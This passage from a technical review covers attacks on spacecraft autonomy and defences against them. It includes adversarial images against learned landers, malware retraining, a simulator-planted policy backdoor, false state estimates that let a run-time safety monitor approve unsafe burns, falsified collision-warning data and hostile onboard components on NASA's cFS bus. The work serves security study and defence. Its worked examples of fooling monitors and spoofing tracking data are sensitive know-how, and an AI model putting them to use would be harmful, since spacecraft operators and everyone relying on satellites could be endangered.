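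Both detectors were less accurate when the attack stopped after 30 steps and clean images returned. The original detector's accuracy fell to 90.16%, raising its error rate from about 4% to 10%, and the transformer's fell to 92.92%. By then the attack had pushed the lander into situations absent from the detectors' training, so they had to tell altered images from unfamiliar ones. A strong gust of wind might cause the same problem, producing false alarms when the lander most depended on its camera.

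Neither Wang and Aouf nor ESA tested a response to the alarm. Discarding suspicious images would leave this lander with nothing to steer by, because it has no other sensor. Wang and Aouf left out other sensors to save power and computing, but earlier learned landers that they cite also used altimeter data, and one added lidar. A lander with gyroscopes and a radar altimeter could fly on those for a short time, and an attacker would have to falsify their readings as well as the images. ESA also says that the team never tested the landing system on real images.

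### Two attacks in NASA's flight-software simulator

Thummala and colleagues ran their attacks in a simulation of NASA's core Flight System software, using OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing AI programs with that software. They criticised earlier studies for attacking a model in isolation without explaining how the attack would get on board. They describe a route for their own attacks, but the attacks are crude.

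One experiment used sensor data from a suborbital flight of New Shepard, Blue Origin's reusable rocket. A simple model learned to predict one component of the rocket's change in velocity from its other velocity and angle measurements. Malware then raised the model's learning rate and retrained it. The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, θ:

new θ = θ − η × (slope of the error at θ)

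Suppose the error is θ², so its slope is 2θ and the best value of θ is 0. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.8, so it shrinks towards 0. With η = 1.1, each step multiplies θ by −1.2, so it overshoots 0 by more each time, and after 100 steps it is about 80 million times its starting value.

The same thing happened to the model, whose mean squared error ranged from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 8.8 × 10²⁵ at learning rates between 0.62 and 0.90. The square root of the highest figure is about 9 × 10¹², so if the velocities were in metres per second, a typical error would be about 30,000 times the speed of light.

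This attack sabotages training, and any sanity check would detect it. Software could compare the retrained model's predictions with a few known measurements, or reject velocities that no rocket can reach. The model was also sensitive to the learning rate before the attack. In the team's baseline, it worked at a rate of 0.001, but its error reached about 3 × 10²² at 0.05. The model's predictions did not steer anything, so the experiment did not show a spacecraft leaving its path. The attacker would also need write access to the spacecraft's storage.

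*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a stealthier way to corrupt training, in which an attacker who controls the simulator plants a backdoor in the policy without changing or even observing the rewards. The demonstration used a small wheeled robot at an intersection. Spacecraft policies also learn in simulators, sometimes with outside software, so a similar attack could take place long before launch and go unnoticed in testing. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack on a spacecraft policy.

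Thummala and colleagues' other experiment used NASA's video of the Perseverance rover landing on Mars. They extracted the part in which the spacecraft was choosing where to land, split it into frames, and ran a crater detector on them. Malware on the software bus added noise to each frame before it reached the detector. The detector found craters with more than 50% confidence in the clean frames but missed them in the noisy ones.

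The malware replaced each pixel's brightness with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean was the original brightness. The typical change is the square root of the mean, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 out of 255 would change by about 10 levels. This noise does not depend on the detector. Thummala and colleagues chose it "for simplicity" and note that FGSM would have been harder to see. Their result is therefore better evidence of this detector's poor tolerance of speckle than of what a skilled attacker could achieve. The experiment also did not test Perseverance's own navigation, which matched camera images to a map made from orbit.

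### Random disturbances and chosen ones

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) examined how much worse deliberately chosen disturbances can be than random noise for a simulated Moon lander. They trained a landing policy under random disturbances, then trained a second policy, the adversary, to make the first one land as far from its target as possible.

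The adversary could push the lander with an outside force, misalign its thrust and make its engine less efficient. It had to keep these disturbances within the same limits as the random ones and change them gradually. It still made the landings much less accurate, even though the landing policy received the exact size of every disturbance as an input. Random testing had missed sequences of disturbances that together did far more harm.

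Training the lander against this adversary improved its results under strong disturbances but made it less precise under some mild ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call their results preliminary. The adversary is a testing tool and not a realistic attacker, since nobody can push on a descending lander at will. It also did not interfere with the sensors. Still, the experiment suggests that a policy's success under random noise is a poor predictor of its success against an intelligent opponent.

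Few developers of learned spacecraft controllers seem to plan for the worst case. Lu and colleagues checked a set of application studies and found none that used a formal method to optimise a policy for the worst outcome across a range of possible conditions.

### Docking, inspection and pursuit

Apparently no one has published an attack on a learned policy for spacecraft docking, inspection or pursuit. The closest recent work, *ASGARD* (2026), concerns drones. It divides attacks on learned controllers into those that falsify what the policy observes, tamper with its training, or change its commands after it issues them. According to earlier research it cites, training a policy against altered commands helps only partly, so *ASGARD* tries to correct the commands during flight. For spacecraft, false observations are a more realistic threat than altered commands, since an attacker who can alter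 every thrust command already controls the thrusters.

Studies of orbital pursuit include an opponent that can only manoeuvre. Lu and colleagues describe policies that learn to chase or evade other simulated spacecraft, but caution that the results apply only to the kinds of opponent and information assumed in the tests. One of these studies gave both sides shared knowledge of the orbits. A real opponent could hide a manoeuvre or fly in a way that never occurred in training, without breaking into any software.

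Giving the learned part less authority can limit the damage from an attack. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Sportelli, Barr and colleagues, 2026) simulated a chaser among hostile spacecraft. A conventional controller planned each move within fixed constraints, and the learned layer only adjusted that controller's settings. If someone misled the learned layer, the chaser might fly badly, but the constraints would still apply.

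### A monitor that can overrule the policy

Control engineers have a more general way to handle unreliable policies, called run-time assurance. A simple filter program checks every command before it reaches the thrusters and replaces any that would make the craft unsafe. Engineers can analyse the filter mathematically without proving anything about the neural network. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) calls this kind of filter the standard approach.

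Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested it on a simulated docking. Their main safety rule is a speed limit that shrinks with distance:

h = 0.2 + 2nd − v ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to the target in metres, v is the chaser's speed relative to the target in metres per second, and n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second. The margin h is how far the chaser is below the limit.

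The chaser can be within the limit and still be unable to brake in time. The monitor therefore keeps it in states from which at least one available command leads to another permitted state. In the simplest version, the monitor predicts the result of the policy's command and lets the command through if the predicted state is safe. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over.

Suppose the chaser is 100 m from the target and moving towards it at 0.38 m/s. The speed limit at that distance is 0.2 + 0.205 = 0.405 m/s, so the margin is 0.025 m/s. The policy commands a burn that would raise the speed to 0.45 m/s within a second. The predicted margin is about −0.045 m/s, so the monitor blocks the burn and the backup controller brakes.

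A gentler version changes the policy's command only as much as necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) applies it to turning a spacecraft. In its simplest form, the rule is:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot shrink at all.

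The monitor works whatever the cause of a bad command. If an altered image made a policy accelerate towards its target, a monitor with correct readings from another sensor would still brake. But it enforces only the rules its designers gave it. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulation, the speed limit at 20 m, where the docking zone begins, is 0.241 m/s. Any arrival above 0.2 m/s counts as a crash, so a chaser could obey the speed limit all the way in and still crash.

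Policies can also come to depend on the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies in docking and in a simpler balancing task, some with a monitor and some without. In one two-dimensional docking test, policies trained with a monitor succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off, apparently because they had learned to rely on it for some of the braking. Penalising a policy whenever the monitor intervened reduced this dependence in some tests. An attacker who disabled the monitor would do the most harm to a policy that had not learned to operate without it.

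### When the monitor has a false estimate

The monitor calculates its margin from the estimated state, which Hamilton and colleagues assumed was accurate. The table shows what happens when the estimate is wrong, for a chaser that is actually 100 m away and moving at 0.45 m/s, which is too fast.

| Estimate supplied to the monitor | Calculated limit | Calculated margin | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
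| Correct: 100 m, 0.45 m/s | 0.405 m/s | −0.045 m/s | Brakes |
| False distance: 130 m, 0.45 m/s | 0.467 m/s | +0.017 m/s | None |
| False speed: 100 m, 0.35 m/s | 0.405 m/s | +0.055 m/s | None |

In general:

true margin = calculated margin − 0.00205 × (overestimate of distance) − (underestimate of speed)

Under this rule, a false speed is more dangerous than a false distance. Underestimating the speed by 0.1 m/s does as much harm as overestimating the distance by about 49 m. An attacker may be able to create a false speed by falsifying the distance readings, because many systems calculate speed from successive distances. If the attacker adds an error to the distance that grows by 0.1 m every second, the system underestimates its approach speed by 0.1 m/s.

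A rule about position is more sensitive to false distances. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the docking point is 3 m outside a spherical keep-out zone, so a position error of 3 m could bring the chaser to the edge of the zone while the filter still calculated full clearance. Errors in the opposite direction would make a monitor brake without cause and could prevent docking.

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. If it shares the policy's camera and estimator, the same false reading reaches both, and the monitor approves the command that the attack produced.

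*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) goes further by assuming an attacker who can falsify several sensors at will. Its filter calculates every state consistent with the readings, given a limit on how many sensors are compromised, and chooses a command that is safe for all of them. If a lidar showed the target at 100 m and a camera showed 130 m, and either could be false, the chaser would obey the speed limit for 100 m. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the method to sensors with ordinary noise and demonstrates it on a drone.

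This protection works only if the attacker leaves enough sensors untouched, so it could not help Wang and Aouf's lander, which has only one. It also makes the craft more cautious, and sometimes no command is safe for every possible state. For example, a lander that might be either 10 m or 100 m above the ground may have to brake hard at once if it is at 10 m but save its fuel if it is at 100 m.

### A learned controller with a proved error bound

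Some learned controllers come with a guarantee. *Neural-Rendezvous* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes one for flying past interstellar objects, which can approach at tens of kilometres per second. A neural network imitates a slower program that plans the best path, and the network's design limits how sharply its output can change when its input changes. A conventional feedback rule then corrects the network's command when necessary to keep the craft converging on its path.

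Tsukamoto and colleagues proved that, with a probability that can be calculated, the expected miss distance stays below a certain bound. The effect of the craft's initial error shrinks exponentially during the approach. If the navigation error settles to a constant level c, the bound on a long approach tends towards:

Lc / (mαλ)

L measures how much the feedback correction changes when the estimate changes, m is the spacecraft's final mass, and α and λ set how quickly the controller removes errors. In simulated encounters with 100 possible objects, the spacecraft came within 0.2 km of the intended point in 99% of cases. Each calculation took less than a millisecond.

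The bound covers errors in the estimated states of the spacecraft and its target. Tsukamoto and colleagues add that similar proofs can cover random disturbances, imperfect thruster firings and inaccuracies in the model of the craft's motion. But the theorem assumes that a separate navigation system keeps estimation errors within a known limit. A spoofed reading that keeps the error within this limit is covered in principle, because the assumption is about the error's size, not its cause. If an attacker pushes the error past the limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

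A designer could therefore set the limit to the largest false reading that the navigation checks would miss. The bound grows in proportion to c, so weak checks would make it too loose to be useful.

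## Simulated attacks on constellations and collision warnings

A docking or landing craft navigates mainly with its own sensors, but a satellite in a large constellation also relies on outside tracking data and collision warnings. False data could make it waste fuel or ignore a real danger. The best-known simulation of such an attack, from 2019, covers only false alarms. Evidence for the other dangers comes from calculations and from unintentional errors that operators already report.

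### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

Satellites in a large constellation orbit in shells, each at its own altitude. Those in the same shell travel at the same speed, so they need only small burns to keep their spacing.

*Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how self-driving satellites in mega-constellations avoid other objects. An operator works out its satellites' orbits from onboard GPS or ground radar and publishes their predicted paths, called an ephemeris. The US military's Space Surveillance Network tracks other objects and shares the results on the Space-Track website. When two predicted paths come close, screening software issues a conjunction data message, which gives the expected time and distance of the approach and the uncertainty of both positions. The operator's software calculates the probability of a collision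 and plans a burn if that probability exceeds a threshold. The satellite usually speeds up or slows down slightly so it reaches the crossing point before or after the other object.

Starlink satellites manoeuvre to avoid collisions without waiting for human approval. In a July filing to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to 31 May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. First-generation satellites averaged 36 a year each and second-generation satellites averaged 46. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports that the total for the past year was more than three times that for 2024.

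These numbers are high partly because SpaceX is cautious. A Starlink satellite moves if the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. It also moves for some close passes regardless of the calculated probability.

### How the stated uncertainty changes the decision

The probability depends on how well the operator knows the two positions, as well as on how close the objects should come. For a fast pass between objects much smaller than the uncertainty, a simple approximation is:

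P ≈ [R² / (2σ²)] × exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here d is the predicted miss distance, R is the distance between the objects' centres at which they would touch, and σ is the combined uncertainty of their positions, which the formula treats as equal in all directions perpendicular to their relative motion. Suppose R is 10 m and d is 500 m.

| Stated uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Industry threshold (1 in 10,000) | Starlink threshold (3 in 10 million) |
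|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | Stay | Stay |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | Stay | Move |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Move | Move |
| 2,000 m | 1 in 83,000 | Stay | Move |
| 15,000 m | 1 in 4.5 million | Stay | Stay |

With an uncertainty of 100 m, the operator can be confident that the objects will miss. With an uncertainty of 15,000 m, the object could be almost anywhere in a large region, so it is unlikely to be where the satellite is. Analysts call this second effect probability dilution, and it makes a pass look safe because the object's position is poorly known.

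An attacker could therefore change the decision without altering the predicted positions. If the true uncertainty is 350 m, reducing it to 100 m in the message would hide the danger from both kinds of operator. Increasing it to 2,000 m would hide the danger only from an operator using the industry threshold. If the true uncertainty is 100 m, increasing it to 350 m would cause a needless burn. Real uncertainty is usually stretched along the direction of travel, so the numbers would differ, but the same methods would work.

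Starlink's low threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real conjunction but easier to fake one. With R at 10 m, the formula cannot give a probability above 1 in 10,000 if the predicted miss is more than about 610 m, whatever the uncertainty. For Starlink's threshold, that distance is about 11 km.

Errors of this kind already occur without an attacker. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties. Solar storms make the uncertainty larger, because they change the drag on satellites unpredictably. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can reach several kilometres in a storm, enough for probability dilution to affect the industry threshold.

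### The Cyber-ASAT simulation

In 2019 Pavur and Martinovic, in *The Cyber-ASAT*, simulated an attack on tracking data. (ASAT stands for anti-satellite weapon.) They assumed the attacker could already alter the data, for instance through malware on the servers that distribute it, so they did not test a break-in. They suggested several other places to tamper with the data, from the radar sensors to the operator's computers, and thought some would be much harder to reach than others.

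The simulated attacker altered two-line element sets, a standard format for orbits that dates from the punch-card era and has no security features. The format also has no field for uncertainty, so the attack had to change the published orbit itself. For each target satellite, software found the five pieces of debris due to pass closest in the next 72 hours. It then searched for small changes to their published orbits that would bring a predicted pass within 1 km. The search used a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations, keeps the best and recombines them.

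Pavur and Martinovic tested the method on 111 satellites of the Iridium communications constellation and 529 pieces of debris. Before the attack, no predicted pass was within 1 km. The software produced a false close pass for more than 93% of the satellites, taking about six minutes for each on an ordinary computer. The false miss distances averaged about 600 m, and the smallest was 2 m.

The attack changed only the forecasts of how close debris would pass, and the simulation did not include an operator deciding whether to move the satellite. A forecast miss of 600 m might not be enough to prompt a move. If a pass within 5 m counts as a collision, the figure Thiele and colleagues use, the formula above cannot give a probability as high as 1 in 10,000 for any miss beyond about 300 m. But Pavur and Martinovic stopped searching at the first pass under 1 km, and their results suggest that a longer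 search would often have found a closer one.

It is also unclear whether operators would have noticed the changes. Pavur and Martinovic set arbitrary limits on the size of the changes because they knew of no study of how operators check tracking data. At Iridium's altitude, those limits let the software shift an orbit by up to about 12 km by tilting it, or move its lowest point by up to about 70 km. The published orbits are normally accurate to about 1 km, so comparing each new entry with the previous day's should expose the largest changes. The software did not search for the smallest change that would work.

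A single false alarm does the victim little harm. Chen and colleagues cite a budget of about 350 avoidance manoeuvres for each Starlink satellite, which would last 7.6 years at 46 a year. One extra manoeuvre every week would cut that to 3.6 years. This would be expensive for the operator, but the attacker would have to keep deceiving the same satellites for years. A false alarm could do more harm by sending a satellite towards a real object. Good avoidance software checks the new path too, so the attacker would probably have to falsify that object's data as well.

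Pavur and Martinovic argue that an attacker could instead hide a real conjunction and destroy the satellite, but they did not simulate this. The attacker would have to wait for a suitable conjunction, and even one with a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, ten times the industry threshold, would almost always end in a miss. Hiding warnings is therefore a poor way to destroy a chosen satellite, but it would be more dangerous if it affected thousands of satellites for a long time.

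### More sources and less time to check them

In 2019 Pavur and Martinovic wrote that operators' trust in shared tracking data was essentially blind, because few could verify it. Only the US military network was thought to track objects as small as 10 cm worldwide.

SpaceX now has a large independent source of tracking data. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a system that uses nearly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites to detect passing objects about 30 million times a day. It can screen for conjunctions within minutes instead of the usual hours. SpaceX opened the service to outside operators in August 2026, according to *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (donmcgee, 2026).

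In late 2025 another operator's satellite was due to pass a Starlink satellite at about 9,000 m. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning and cut the predicted distance to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says that slower tracking or a wait for human approval might have prevented this response. Responding this quickly would leave little time to investigate a false warning.

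The US government is also building a civil warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* says that operators have been able to register directly since May 2026. But *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reported in August that it was still a pilot, with more than 70 owners and operators participating. A second service adds protection only if it has its own sensors or data, because two services that republish the same radar measurements would repeat any error in them.

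Even Starlink depends on outside data. SpaceX's July filing lists 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the collision risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were late, inconsistent or inaccurate. In the other three, an outage at Space-Track delayed the warning until it was too late to manoeuvre. SpaceX reports no attack, but the outages had the same effect as jamming the warning service, even though Stargaze was already working.

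### How one manoeuvre can cause others

Falsifying the orbit of a single object could affect many satellites at once. SpaceX reported in its filing that Starlink satellites manoeuvred 1,809 times in six months, or about ten times a day, to avoid one Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji. An attacker who exaggerated the uncertainty in such an object's orbit might trigger many more manoeuvres.

Chen and colleagues found that avoidance manoeuvres can also spread within a constellation. When a satellite speeds up or slows down to avoid debris, it moves closer to a neighbour in its own shell. The neighbour may then move away, and so on. They used tracking data to trace one chain of 22 steps that began when a NASA satellite approached a Starlink satellite in 2023. In the worst case they found, avoiding one outside object led to 41 further manoeuvres.

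A chain grows or dies out depending on how strongly each satellite reacts. Over 22 steps, the disturbance grows about eightfold if each satellite moves 10% more than the one before it, and shrinks to a tenth if each moves 10% less. But weaker reactions let satellites drift closer together, so the operator would have to space them further apart. Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite also adjust to the neighbour behind it. In a test using real Starlink data, this made the fleet's fuel last eight times as long.

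The simulations did not include an attacker. A false warning should start the same kind of chain as a real one, because the satellites respond to the predicted approach and not to the debris itself. But the figures describe an older Starlink, whose satellites moved when the probability of collision reached 1 in 100,000, about 33 times the present threshold. SpaceX has since changed its rules and much of its fleet, so the chains may now be longer or shorter.

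### False data from a partner

Satellites in close formation exchange position data directly. Suppose a follower has to stay 100 m behind its leader and calculates the gap from the position the leader reports. If a compromised leader reports a position 20 m ahead of its true one, the follower closes the real gap to 80 m while its software still calculates 100 m. Encrypting or signing the message would not help, because it comes from the genuine leader. The follower would need to measure the distance itself, for example with a lidar or by timing a radio signal.

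Satellites that train a shared model face a similar risk. Thummala and colleagues warned that one member can send the others a corrupted update. Suppose ten satellites average their proposed changes to one of the model's weights, and nine propose +0.1. The tenth can change the average to −0.2 by proposing −2.9. Using the median would keep the result at +0.1. The median would protect less well if the honest satellites disagreed widely, because the attacker could then choose a harmful value within the normal range. This example is a calculation, not a test on spacecraft, and a real formation might have other checks.

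### How soon a collision could follow

An attack that stopped avoidance altogether would be much more serious than a few false warnings. Thiele and colleagues estimated how long it would take for a collision to become likely, using a measure they call the CRASH Clock. They treat satellites like particles in a gas. For identical satellites in one shell, the collision rate is:

rate = ½ × n² × A × v × V

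Here n is the number of satellites per unit of volume, A is the area within which a pass counts as a possible collision, v is the typical relative speed, and V is the volume of the shell. Starlink's crowded shell at 550 km had about 2 satellites per 10 million cubic kilometres. Thiele and colleagues counted any pass within about 10 m, which gives an area of 300 m², and used a speed of 10 km/s. This gives about 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days.

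Including the other satellites, debris and rocket bodies in low orbit in the calculation reduced the expected time to a possible collision to 5.5 days for June 2025. The figure was 164 days for January 2018 and had fallen to 2.5 days by 4 May 2026, which implies a 33% chance of at least one possible collision in the first 24 hours.

These are estimates of possible collisions, because two satellites can pass within 10 m without touching. With smaller areas based on average satellite sizes, the June 2025 figure rises from 5.5 to 23 days. But the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* notes that the calculation leaves out objects too small to track. Thiele and colleagues also simulated the real orbits and found a pass within 100 m every 42 minutes, while the formula predicted one every 60. This supports the gas model, though the simulation used only one starting date.

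The calculation assumes that every satellite stops manoeuvring and loses control of its orientation. Falsifying one source of tracking data would have a much smaller effect. However, most of the risk comes from SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The June 2025 figure was about 6 days for possible collisions involving a Starlink satellite, close to the 5.5 days for all objects. A fault or intrusion that disabled Starlink's collision avoidance could therefore create much of the danger on its own, although other operators could still steer around its satellites. SpaceX would probably have a few days to restore the system before a collision became likely.

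### Cross-checks, signatures and limits on automation

Comparing independent sources is the most direct defence against false tracking data, but it can miss small falsifications. Suppose two trackers each locate a piece of debris to within 100 m (one standard deviation), and an operator raises an alarm if they disagree by more than about 420 m, which is three standard deviations of the difference between them. If the debris is heading straight for the satellite and an attacker shifts one tracker's data by 400 m, the check may miss it. With R at 10 m and σ at 100 m, the formula gives a collision probability of about 1 in 600,000 from the false data alone, which is below the industry threshold but high enough to move a Starlink satellite. The unaltered data alone give 1 in 200. An operator could calculate the probability from each source separately and act on the higher one. That would make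 a conjunction harder to hide, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Digital signatures can show who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it since. *EphemeriShield* (2021), written in response to attacks like the Cyber-ASAT, goes further by proposing a shared ledger in which tracking organisations with verified identities record their data. This would preserve a common history of each orbit and make sources easier to compare. The paper also points out that the tracking organisation itself might alter the data, which a signature would not reveal. Similarly, an operator could mislead its neighbours without hacking anything, by signing and publishing a false plan for its own satellite, and only independent tracking would expose the lie. An operator can more easily check data about its own satellites, because it usually knows their orbits better than anyone else.

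Another defence is to limit what a satellite may do in response to a single warning. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that a collision probability above a threshold should not by itself authorise a burn, because the probability is an estimate that depends on the quality of the data. NASA's process includes a separate step in which analysts assess the risk before anyone plans a manoeuvre. Analysts could not do this for every Starlink manoeuvre, because there are more than 1,100 a day, and in the late-2025 case a delay might have been dangerous.

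Software could apply the limits instead. It could require a second source when there is time, and cap the fuel a satellite may use on unconfirmed warnings. If urgent warnings didn't need a second source, an attacker would make every false warning urgent, so the fuel cap would have to cover urgent warnings too. Setting that cap is difficult because a satellite that had used up its allowance on false warnings might ignore a real one.

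## Emulated satellites with a hostile component inside

A flight computer depends on data from the satellite's own components, whereas an operator who doubts a collision warning can compare it with other data. In 2026, two research teams tested what happens when a component is hostile. Both used emulated satellites, which run real flight software with simulated hardware.

### A hostile star tracker

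McAmis and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, connected NASA's core Flight System (cFS) to Basilisk, a program that simulates how spacecraft move. Once a second, an emulated star tracker reported the satellite's orientation, and the attitude software used it to command the reaction wheels. Basilisk then calculated how the satellite turned.

Each test began with a command to turn by about 106°, which a healthy satellite completed within 30 seconds. The attack started after a short delay, and the test stopped if the satellite had not reached its goal after 120 seconds. The team averaged the results of five trials for each test. In some tests, the satellite had a single star tracker, which was hostile. In others, it had three, one of them hostile, and the software combined their readings.

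The team mainly had in mind a star tracker whose software someone had altered before delivery, so the attacker would not need a laser to imitate a star pattern.

To score each test, the team added up the pointing error over time:

score = ∫ θ(t) dt

Here θ is the angle between the satellite's actual orientation and its goal, in radians. An error of 1 radian (57°) that lasts 10 seconds adds 10 to the score. A healthy satellite scored about 5.1. One that stayed at its starting orientation for the full 120 seconds would score about 222.

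An optional cFS program called the limit checker monitored the readings. Each reading was a quaternion, a set of four numbers between −1 and 1 that describes an orientation. The limit checker could switch off a tracker if these numbers went out of range, or if they changed by too much or too little between readings several times in a row. Too little change may mean that the sensor has frozen.

| Test | One star tracker | Three star trackers |
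|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| False values, loose upper limit (0.1) | 229 | 81 |
| False values, tight upper limit (0.0001) | 161 | 157 |
| Bursts of two readings, tracker left on | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Bursts of two readings, tracker switched off | 192 | 5.2 |

### False values at a permitted pace

In the false-value attack, the hostile tracker changed all four numbers every second by an amount halfway between the lower and upper limits. The limit checker never flagged the changes, and the satellite never reached its goal. With one tracker and a loose limit, the pointing error averaged at least 109°, and the plots show the satellite tumbling.

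When the limit was loose, two honest trackers reduced the score to about 35% of its single-tracker value, close to the one third expected if the software averaged the three readings.

With the tight limit, the honest trackers hardly helped, possibly because the limit checker switched them off. While a satellite turns, an honest tracker's readings change by much more than 0.0001 a second, so after six alarms in a row the limit checker would remove both honest trackers and leave only the hostile one. McAmis and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, but removing the honest trackers would explain why a stricter limit nearly doubled the score.

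The same limits looked safe in tests without an attack. With six alarms required, even an upper limit of 0.00001 caused no failures, although almost every reading during a turn should exceed it. The healthy satellite probably reached its goal, which ended the test, before a sixth alarm could have any effect. In a longer turn, the alarms might have shut down a healthy tracker.

When the limit checker needed only two alarms, tight limits ruined healthy turns, with scores of about 169. Three healthy trackers made no difference, because all three recorded the same motion and their readings crossed the limit together.

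### Right values at the wrong time

The team's other attack changed the timing of the tracker's readings but not their values. The tracker held back readings and released them in bursts, for example sending nothing for three seconds and then three readings at once. Between bursts, the controller had to work with old information.

With one tracker, bursts of two readings raised the score only from 5.1 to 5.6 when the limit checker did not react. Bursts of three raised it to 39. When the limit checker did react, it switched off the satellite's only tracker and the score rose to between 175 and 192, so reacting to bursts of two did far more harm than ignoring them.

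Redundancy seems to have worked well against this attack. With three trackers, the scores stayed within about 2% of normal, whatever the size of the burst. McAmis and colleagues report that the turn took about 3.4% longer and argue that even this delay can sometimes be catastrophic. That may be true for a manoeuvre with a strict deadline, but ordinary irregularities in the timing of honest trackers improved the score by up to 4%.

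The limit checker also cannot count bursts. It checks each message separately, and the first message after a burst arrives after a long gap, so it passes and resets the count to zero. A developer can therefore make the limit checker act on a single burst or not at all.

### The dilemma

Developers have to set limits loose enough for everything a healthy satellite might do, and an attacker can do anything within those limits. Tightening the limits starts to shut down healthy sensors. McAmis and colleagues call this a dilemma because a satellite either performs worse in normal use or cannot survive a hostile component.

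When the team made a single honest tracker's timing more irregular, a healthy satellite scored 173 under a rule against bursts of two. A developer would therefore allow bursts of two, and an attacker could then send them without breaking the rules.

Adding more rules soon becomes impractical. The team's star tracker checks used 51 of the 176 slots in the limit checker's standard table, before counting any checks on the power or temperature systems. The team also had to write its own code to compare successive readings, because the standard program handles only very simple tests.

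The experiment supports the dilemma for defences that set fixed limits for each sensor and switch off any sensor that exceeds them. Other defences might do better. A one-line check could test whether the squares of a quaternion's four numbers add up to 1, as they must. Four steps of the attack as described, starting from the goal orientation and using the loose limit, would bring the total to about 1.2. The check would catch this unless the tracker rescaled its numbers before sending them. The false readings also implied a rotation of roughly 11° a second, which a gyroscope's readings would immediately contradict.

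McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the three trackers with one another would have exposed this version of the attack. They expect a more careful attacker to stay within the limits of that comparison too.

### A component that impersonates a star tracker

A malicious component can impersonate a star tracker and take its place even when the tracker is working correctly. Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) demonstrated this in *Silent Subversion* using NOS3, a NASA simulator that runs cFS with simulated hardware and a ground station. They added a component of the kind a supplier might provide for imaging or health monitoring. It worked normally during testing, and its hidden code stayed inactive until the satellite had been running for a set time.

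When an operator then commanded the star tracker to switch on, the implant switched the real tracker off and sent false orientations in its place once a second. It also sent status reports that showed the tracker as working. The ground station accepted everything as genuine star-tracker data. Its logs could not expose the deception later because they recorded ground commands and satellite telemetry but not messages between onboard components.

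The implant succeeded because the cFS software bus does not check who sent a message. Each message carries a number that marks its type, such as a star-tracker reading. The bus checks the message's format and delivers it to every application subscribed to that type, so any application on board can send a star-tracker reading. This design makes satellites easier to assemble, since an engineer can replace one tracker with another, or with a simulated one, without rewriting the programs that use its readings.

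Vanlyssel and colleagues showed what the operators would see, but did not measure how the satellite's attitude would respond or how large a false reading would have to be to cause a particular pointing error. They tested no flight hardware. Their attacker also needs access to a supplier and detailed knowledge of the satellite's messages. Suppliers often receive that information because they need it to make their parts fit, but the researchers did not assess how likely an attacker is to have such access in real missions.

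Tests before launch might not reveal the implant, because its code can stay inactive until a condition that occurs only in orbit triggers it. The buyer usually cannot read that code either, according to *SpyChain* (2025), an earlier study in the same simulator.

Together the two experiments cover most of an attack. One shows that false readings can turn a satellite the wrong way, and the other shows that such readings can come from somewhere other than the tracker. Neither experiment ran the whole sequence.

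### What else a hostile application can reach

In *Trust Without Boundaries* (August 2026), Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues tested what a hostile application could do with only the permissions that every cFS application receives. It could delete or restart other applications, command devices unrelated to its job, and report events under another application's name. Operators could not reliably tell its commands from those of the proper controller. After the processor restarted, the application resumed its behaviour without new outside instructions.

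All 18 components in the simulator's standard configuration were exposed to at least one of these attacks. They included the thruster, the reaction wheels, the GNSS receiver and OnAIR, the platform that Thummala and colleagues used for their machine-learning experiments. When a component was not exposed to a particular attack, it was because it lacked the function the attack needed, not because a security barrier protected it.

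Applications in cFS also share one area of memory. cFS runs programs listed in its start-up file without checking who wrote them or whether anyone has changed them. More than 40 NASA missions have used cFS, though individual missions may have added their own protections.

The weaknesses extend beyond cFS. The team examined four other open-source systems, including F Prime, which NASA used on its Mars helicopter, and ESA's NanoSat MO Framework, which flew on OPS-SAT. None had a documented, reliable way to identify which component had sent a request. Two of the four run applications as separate processes, which gives some isolation. This comparison is weaker evidence than the cFS experiments because the team relied on documents and selected source code and did not attack any of the four systems.

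### Slow drift through an estimator

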